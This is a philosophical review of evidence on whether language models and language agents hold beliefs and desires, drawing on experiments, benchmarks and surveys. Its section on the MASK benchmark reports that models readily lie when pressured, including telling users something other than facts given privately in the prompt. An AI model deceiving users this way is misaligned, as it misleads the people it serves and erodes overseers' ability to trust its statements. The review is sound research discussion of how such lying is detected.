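Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 500 cases from each of three domains. The model had to judge:

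- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, diabetes and body mass index;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf, given the transcript so far of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them out;
- whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other, given a description of both.

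They asked sixteen questions about each case. Three asked for a likelihood, which the model gave as a number, one of five ranges, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard for deciding to the model, and the other twelve set it in one of three ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another might offer a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A third might state that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who cares only about the average result should make the same decision in response to all three.

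Each framing came in four versions. The table shows what a model should do if it assigns a 15 per cent probability to the patient being ill.

| Threshold for screening | Equivalent bet | Average gain from the bet | Screen, or accept the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | gain 19 or lose 1 | +2.00 | yes |
| 10% | gain 9 or lose 1 | +0.50 | yes |
| 20% | gain 4 or lose 1 | −0.25 | no |
| 33.3% | gain 2 or lose 1 | −0.55 | no |

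The same degree of belief should lead to different choices when the stakes change. This resembles the umbrella test that Herrmann and Levinstein sketched, in which a belief has to combine with a goal.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number, $z$, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. They interpret $z$ as the model's degree of belief. A probability that the model states should equal $z$ on average, with some noise. For the yes-or-no decisions, their assumption amounts to

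$$\Pr(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\operatorname{logit} z\,-\,\operatorname{logit}\tau)}},\qquad \operatorname{logit} z=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the degree of belief at which the model says yes half the time, and $\beta$ measures how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose $\tau$ is 20 per cent. If $\beta$ is 4, the model says yes 20 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 15 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.5, these figures are 46 and 57 per cent, so knowing the degree of belief hardly helps to predict the choice.

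Smolin and Wilder also required $\beta$ to be positive, so that becoming more confident that a patient is ill never makes a model less likely to screen. Without restrictions like this on the relation between $z$ and the answers, one number could have encoded almost any behaviour, however incoherent.

They estimated $\tau$ and $\beta$ for each question from most of the cases and tested their predictions on the rest. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse. Their main score, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

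For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second number alongside $z$ made almost no difference. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking such a model what it believes is the simplest way to find out.

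Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, but that early ones may not be. They ranked the models by capability rather than release date, so their evidence concerns weak models rather than early ones. They kept only the cases in which a model gave usable answers to all sixteen questions. This excluded 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, which may have made the model look more coherent than it is.

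The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, and their thresholds differed from the ones in their instructions. The strongest model came closest to following its instructions, and its choices depended much less on framing. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models can be described as having degrees of belief, since their choices still varied systematically with $z$, but that they may not hold these beliefs as probabilities. People are also sensitive to framing, and few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

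These results fit moderatism well. They show how accurate one kind of belief report is and how that accuracy depends on the model's capability and the wording of the question. But nobody can calculate the error in these reports from a model's capability, as a physicist can calculate the error in Newtonian mechanics from $v/c$.

### New situations and shared causes

Predicting a system's behaviour successfully does not explain why the predictions succeed. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) analysed agency in terms of Dennett's intentional stance. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that even if a system's behaviour fits the stance in every situation observed so far, this gives no reason to expect it to fit in a very different one. jbkjr replied that one can also require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system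 works.

Smolin and Wilder tested this on a small scale. They fitted their formula to two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with the three domains. Finally, they predicted choices when both the framing and the domain were new. Their predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is good evidence that the formula captures something general about the stronger models, although every situation involved a single decision about a yes-or-no question.

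A more serious worry is that $z$ might describe the patient and not the model. Suppose a system had sixteen separate rules, one for each question, and every rule gave more weight to disease the older the patient was. Its answers would agree closely, and one number would predict them all, but only because every rule used the patient's age. Implementationalists need a common cause inside the system, and a common input could produce the same pattern without one.

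Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly addresses this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and only then asked for a probability, five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related experiment, they predicted a model's decisions from its likelihood answers, and its likelihood answers from its decisions. The predictions were generally better when the decision and the answer followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case.

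The patient's details were identical in both conditions, so $z$ must reflect more than the patient. But the answers shared a written text, which the model could reread before each one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also formed a single internal estimate that all its answers depended on. To find out, someone would have to change a candidate for that estimate in the model's activations and see whether all sixteen answers shifted together.

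The experiment also leaves open whether $z$ is a belief of the model or of a single conversation. Likelihood answers that followed different reasoning still predicted decisions better than chance, so the underlying model seems to have fairly stable leanings. But two conversations with the same model can end in different conclusions, so it sometimes makes sense to ascribe a belief to one conversation and not to the model as a whole.

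Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They add that models may form and revise beliefs quite differently from people. Their study provides more evidence about belief than about desire, because the prompts supplied most of the goals.

### What a test for lying assumes

Lying is, roughly, saying what one believes to be false, so detecting a lie requires some idea of what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests language models for lying in two steps. It first gives a model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, then asks about the same matter three times without pressure. For yes-or-no matters, it adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts the belief that these questions reveal, even if that belief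 is mistaken. Another possible result is that the model has no belief about the matter.

The benchmark contains more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), even the best models readily lie under pressure. In one of the six categories, the prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers don't ask what the model believes in these examples, because they assume it believes the facts in the prompt.

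An eliminativist could describe all of this without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the model gives one answer under pressure and another without it. That difference doesn't show that the model is lying, since pressure can also change someone's mind. A nervous pupil may sincerely give the right answer in class and a wrong one to a stern examiner. To call this a lie, the researchers have to assume that the answers given without pressure reveal something that persists while the model says the opposite.

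Smolin and Wilder make this assumption more plausible for capable models, since the models' answers to direct questions predict many of their other choices. But Smolin and Wilder did not put the models under pressure to mislead anyone. A more direct test would look at what else a model does while it is making the false statement. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant tells a guest that the pool is open, though it says the pool is closed whenever an experimenter asks. If it then plans the guest's afternoon around a swim, the pressure may have changed whatever guides its choices. If it plans a trip to the beach instead, it is still using the information it denied, and it would be natural to call its statement a lie.

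### Sentences in a memory file

The models in these tests carried nothing over from one question to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that the case for belief and desire is much stronger for language agents. A language agent is a program built around a language model that also keeps files of observations, goals and plans, written in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent works roughly as follows:

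1. The program writes down what the agent observes and adds it to a memory file.
2. The language model, GPT-3.5, rates how important the memories are and picks out those relevant to the situation.
3. The model draws general conclusions from them, for example about what the agent values.
4. The model writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the file and guides what the agent does. The model can revise the plan when something unexpected happens.

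One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them to the party, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. This series of conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents meet Fodor's three conditions. The sentences in the file can be true or false, their presence in the file affects what the agent does, and people can reason about the agent's behaviour from what it believes and wants. They conclude that the agents have a language of thought, which is English. They think the agents also count as believers under most other theories of belief. Schwitzgebel's theory may be an exception, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the agents have no such experiences, they are borderline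 believers at best under his theory.

The memory file does have one advantage. Ramsey and colleagues could not find a separate part of their network for each proposition, but anyone can open an agent's file and delete the line "The party starts at five." If the agent then stops telling people to come at five and nothing else changes, the line was functioning much like a belief. An experimenter might also have to delete the same information from the agent's plans, but implementationalists already face this problem of duplicate copies.

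However, most of what the agent seems to believe is not in the file. When it invites people to a party, it acts as if guests need to know the time and cannot be in two places at once. These assumptions come from the language model's weights, where it is much less clear whether beliefs are separate from one another. So even if the file contains beliefs, it contains only a few of them, and they depend on knowledge that the agent stores very differently.

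The sentences also have no effect until the language model reads them. If a man writes in his diary that the shop closes at six, the sentence affects what he does only because he can read it and trusts his diary. A language agent could in principle be a complicated version of the machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, which reacts to the shapes of its symbols. But in a language agent, almost everything that makes "the party is at five" lead to sensible actions happens inside the model. To learn how the agent understands that sentence, an experimenter has to study the model's activations, as McCoy and colleagues did.

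Desire is even harder to account for. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's desire that P is the sentence "You desire that P" in its memory. But that sentence looks like a belief about what the agent desires. A student may believe for years that she wants to be a doctor and discover, when she gets a place at medical school, that she doesn't. If the sentence were the desire, the agent could never make this mistake. Fodor avoids the problem by treating belief and desire as different relations to a sentence, whereas on this proposal they differ in the wording of the sentence.

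A defender could answer that the sentence counts as a desire because the program uses it as a goal in the planning step. This account is better, and it can be tested. One agent's file could list the party as a goal in the planning step, while another's records only that a neighbour thinks the agent wants a party. If only the first agent organizes a party, the system distinguishes having a goal from having information about a goal. If both do, the sentence is probably a cue that makes the model write about parties.

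Fodor's third condition also needs more evidence than one successful party. It requires that common-sense generalizations be *largely* true of the agents, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not measure how often those generalizations fail. Smolin and Wilder's method could help if someone used it to check whether a sentence in an agent's file predicts the agent's choices in situations unrelated to the one in which it stored the sentence.

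### The novelist and the puppet

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an objection about a novelist who gives her characters complete sets of beliefs and desires, then works out at each step what each character would do. If an agent in a simulated town has beliefs, her characters seem to have them too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a marionette, however lifelike, has no beliefs, because explaining any of its movements requires reference to the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement, and that the same is true of the novelist's characters. They suggest that a system has mental states only if its behaviour can be explained without reference to anyone else's mental states about that behaviour.

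This condition may count against their own example. In Smallville, a language model receives a description of an agent and some of its memories and produces the agent's plan, which is very close to what the novelist does. If the model has beliefs about what the agent will do, the agent is a marionette and has no beliefs. Their argument therefore works best if the model has no mental states, or at least none about the agent.

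They doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. But if the coherence that Smolin and Wilder found is a reason to ascribe beliefs to a bare model, there is less reason to ascribe them to the Smallville agents. One could reply that the model and the file form a single system, so nothing separate is controlling the agent. Unlike a novelist, who has a life outside her book, the model does nothing in the program except answer its queries.

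### Machines, role players and minimal agents

Views about language models are also divided, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three of them. On the first view, a language model is a mindless machine, and people are wrong to ascribe mental states to it. Supporters often say that a model is "just" predicting the next word or multiplying matrices. Shevlin replies that one system can have several correct descriptions. For example, explaining how warm and cold sensors in the skin fire does not show that people never detect temperature.

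Most people who hold the mindless-machine view are not eliminativists, because they think that humans have beliefs. An implementationalist could also hold the view if she thought that models lacked the right structure. Shevlin mentions, for instance, that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take discomfort at contrary evidence to be part of belief, a condition that a language model is unlikely to meet. The argument from matrix multiplication is riskier for anyone who thinks that humans have beliefs. Like Rosenberg's argument about place cells, it depends on the assumption that a complete lower-level explanation leaves no room for belief, and neurons presumably have such an explanation too.

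Shevlin accepts that the details of the mechanism matter for some mental states. People with aphantasia report no mental images, but many can still do tasks that others do by imagining an object rotating. We say that they do these tasks without images, not that they have unusual images, so the concept of a mental image includes something about how the mind does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep". He thinks that belief and desire are relatively "shallow", because people ascribe them on the basis of behaviour with little regard for what produces it. Egan's robot suggests that this account is incomplete, but it helps explain why people find it easier to say that a chatbot believes something than that it feels sick.

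The second view, proposed by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), is that language models play roles. They suggest treating a chatbot as if it were playing a character or, more precisely, many possible characters at once. People can then use words such as "knows" and "thinks" to predict what it will say without assuming that it has human characteristics it lacks. This view helps explain some strange statements. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The model could not do this, but the statement makes sense as something a character would say.

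This view is close to fictionalism, though its supporters apply it to models rather than people. Shevlin distinguishes a stronger version, on which models have no mental states at all, from Shanahan's more cautious one. He objects to the stronger version because role play normally needs a player. An actor can portray an angry man convincingly because she has real intentions and knows how angry people behave. A defender might compare a model to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which several people each add to a picture while seeing only part of it. The result can look planned although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices, better than today's assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web and respond to new information.

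Smolin and Wilder's results support him. Even if a model is only playing a careful doctor, something has to keep the doctor's estimate of the risk steady from one question to the next. The role-play theorist can say that this estimate is the character's and not the model's, but then the dispute is partly about which of them has the belief. How long the character lasts may also matter, since *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires.

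Shevlin is most sympathetic to the third view, that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with something like beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. A model loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, and it presumably feels no distress at giving up a conviction. But human beliefs vary too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they do not integrate this with their other beliefs about the world. Shevlin suggests rating such states on several scales, such as how well they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs.

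This comes close to moderatism and to Schwitzgebel's account, since a system can be more or less of a believer. But it doesn't exclude implementationalism. Insects and vertebrates can both see, although they detect light with different kinds of cell. Shevlin thinks scientists might likewise find a real kind of state that people and language models share, even though different mechanisms produce it. If they don't find one, people and language models will be similar only in their behaviour.

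### A modest case for ascribing beliefs

Shevlin also defends "modest inflationism" in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues including Grzankowski and Keeling. They argue that people may ascribe undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to language models unless there is a good reason not to, but they are more cautious about consciousness. Most of the paper deals with two possible reasons for not ascribing mental states to the models.

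The first objection is that a model's abilities often break down when someone changes the task slightly. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model can fail for reasons other than lacking an ability. A model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, so this mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

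These replies are fair, but an inflationist could use them to excuse almost any failure, so she should say in advance which mistakes would count against her view. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is useful because a model's score falls whenever its answers are inconsistent with one another, whatever the reason, and weaker models did score badly.

The second reason is that training explains what the models do. They learned to predict text written by people who have beliefs, so they naturally sound as if they have beliefs too. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this explanation counts against belief only if the two are incompatible. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to learn to reason. The training explanation also fits anything a model does, so it doesn't help predict the next answer. They accept that it is a stronger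 objection to models' reports of conscious experience, since the training data contain many such reports to copy.

They then define a minimal kind of belief, "F-belief", based on Fodor's account. A system has an F-belief if some internal state carries the content and plays the usual causal role. They argue that this would be a genuine mental state even if human belief involves more. Modest inflationism is closer to implementationalism here, because an F-belief needs a vehicle, though its supporters say it is also compatible with Dennett's view. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish an F-belief. Coherent answers make one more likely, but only an intervention could show that a state with the right content produced them.

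### Seeing minds too readily

Modest inflationists give some weight to the fact that many people talk to chatbots as if they had minds. The obvious objection is that people attribute minds far too readily. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people small geometrical shapes moving about, viewers described the shapes in terms of beliefs and desires, though nobody thinks that such shapes have any.

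People who ascribe beliefs to robots may not think the robots really have them. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, points out that researchers often record these ascriptions but seldom ask whether people take the beliefs to be real. Someone who says a robot "thinks the cup is on the table" might mean it literally, be telling a kind of story, or be using "thinks" for something in the robot that is not mental. She might also have no opinion about whether the robot has a mind, or be using the word only to predict what it will do. Datteri notes that one can accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it.

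Datteri's possibilities closely match the philosophical positions on human beliefs. They also show why how often people use mental words for machines is weak evidence of what those people believe. Thellman and Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, know of no evidence that people's views about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict the robot's behaviour. If those views have no effect, people could constantly rely on belief talk and still disagree about what it refers to.

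Surveys give more direct evidence, though mostly about whether people think chatbots are conscious. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) had people estimate the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and about two-thirds gave an answer above zero. Even someone who is almost certain that it has none would give such an answer. Shevlin also reports a larger survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Even that result is weak evidence about whether people attribute beliefs to chatbots, because a person can think that a chatbot knows the capital of France without thinking that it feels anything.

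Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people's ascriptions of beliefs are evidence, but that further facts can defeat this evidence. In their example, someone is taken in by a first conversation with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966. Facts about how ELIZA worked count against her ascription, even if she keeps making it. They also say that the ascriptions are mainly evidence about what words like "belief" mean. If people readily apply the word to language models, anyone whose theory reserves it for human brains needs to explain why those people are wrong. Similarly, everyday use of "plant" helps biologists decide which group of organisms the word refers to, even though they have to tell people that kelp is not a plant.

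This is a reasonable defence, but companies heavily influence the evidence. Shevlin himself emphasizes that developers design some chatbots to seem human, with first-person talk, emotional language and ways of building a relationship. The more a company trains a product to make people ascribe a mind to it, the less we learn about the product or the meaning of "belief" when they do.

Evidence about predictions is less vulnerable to this. A charming manner would not have raised any model's score in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.
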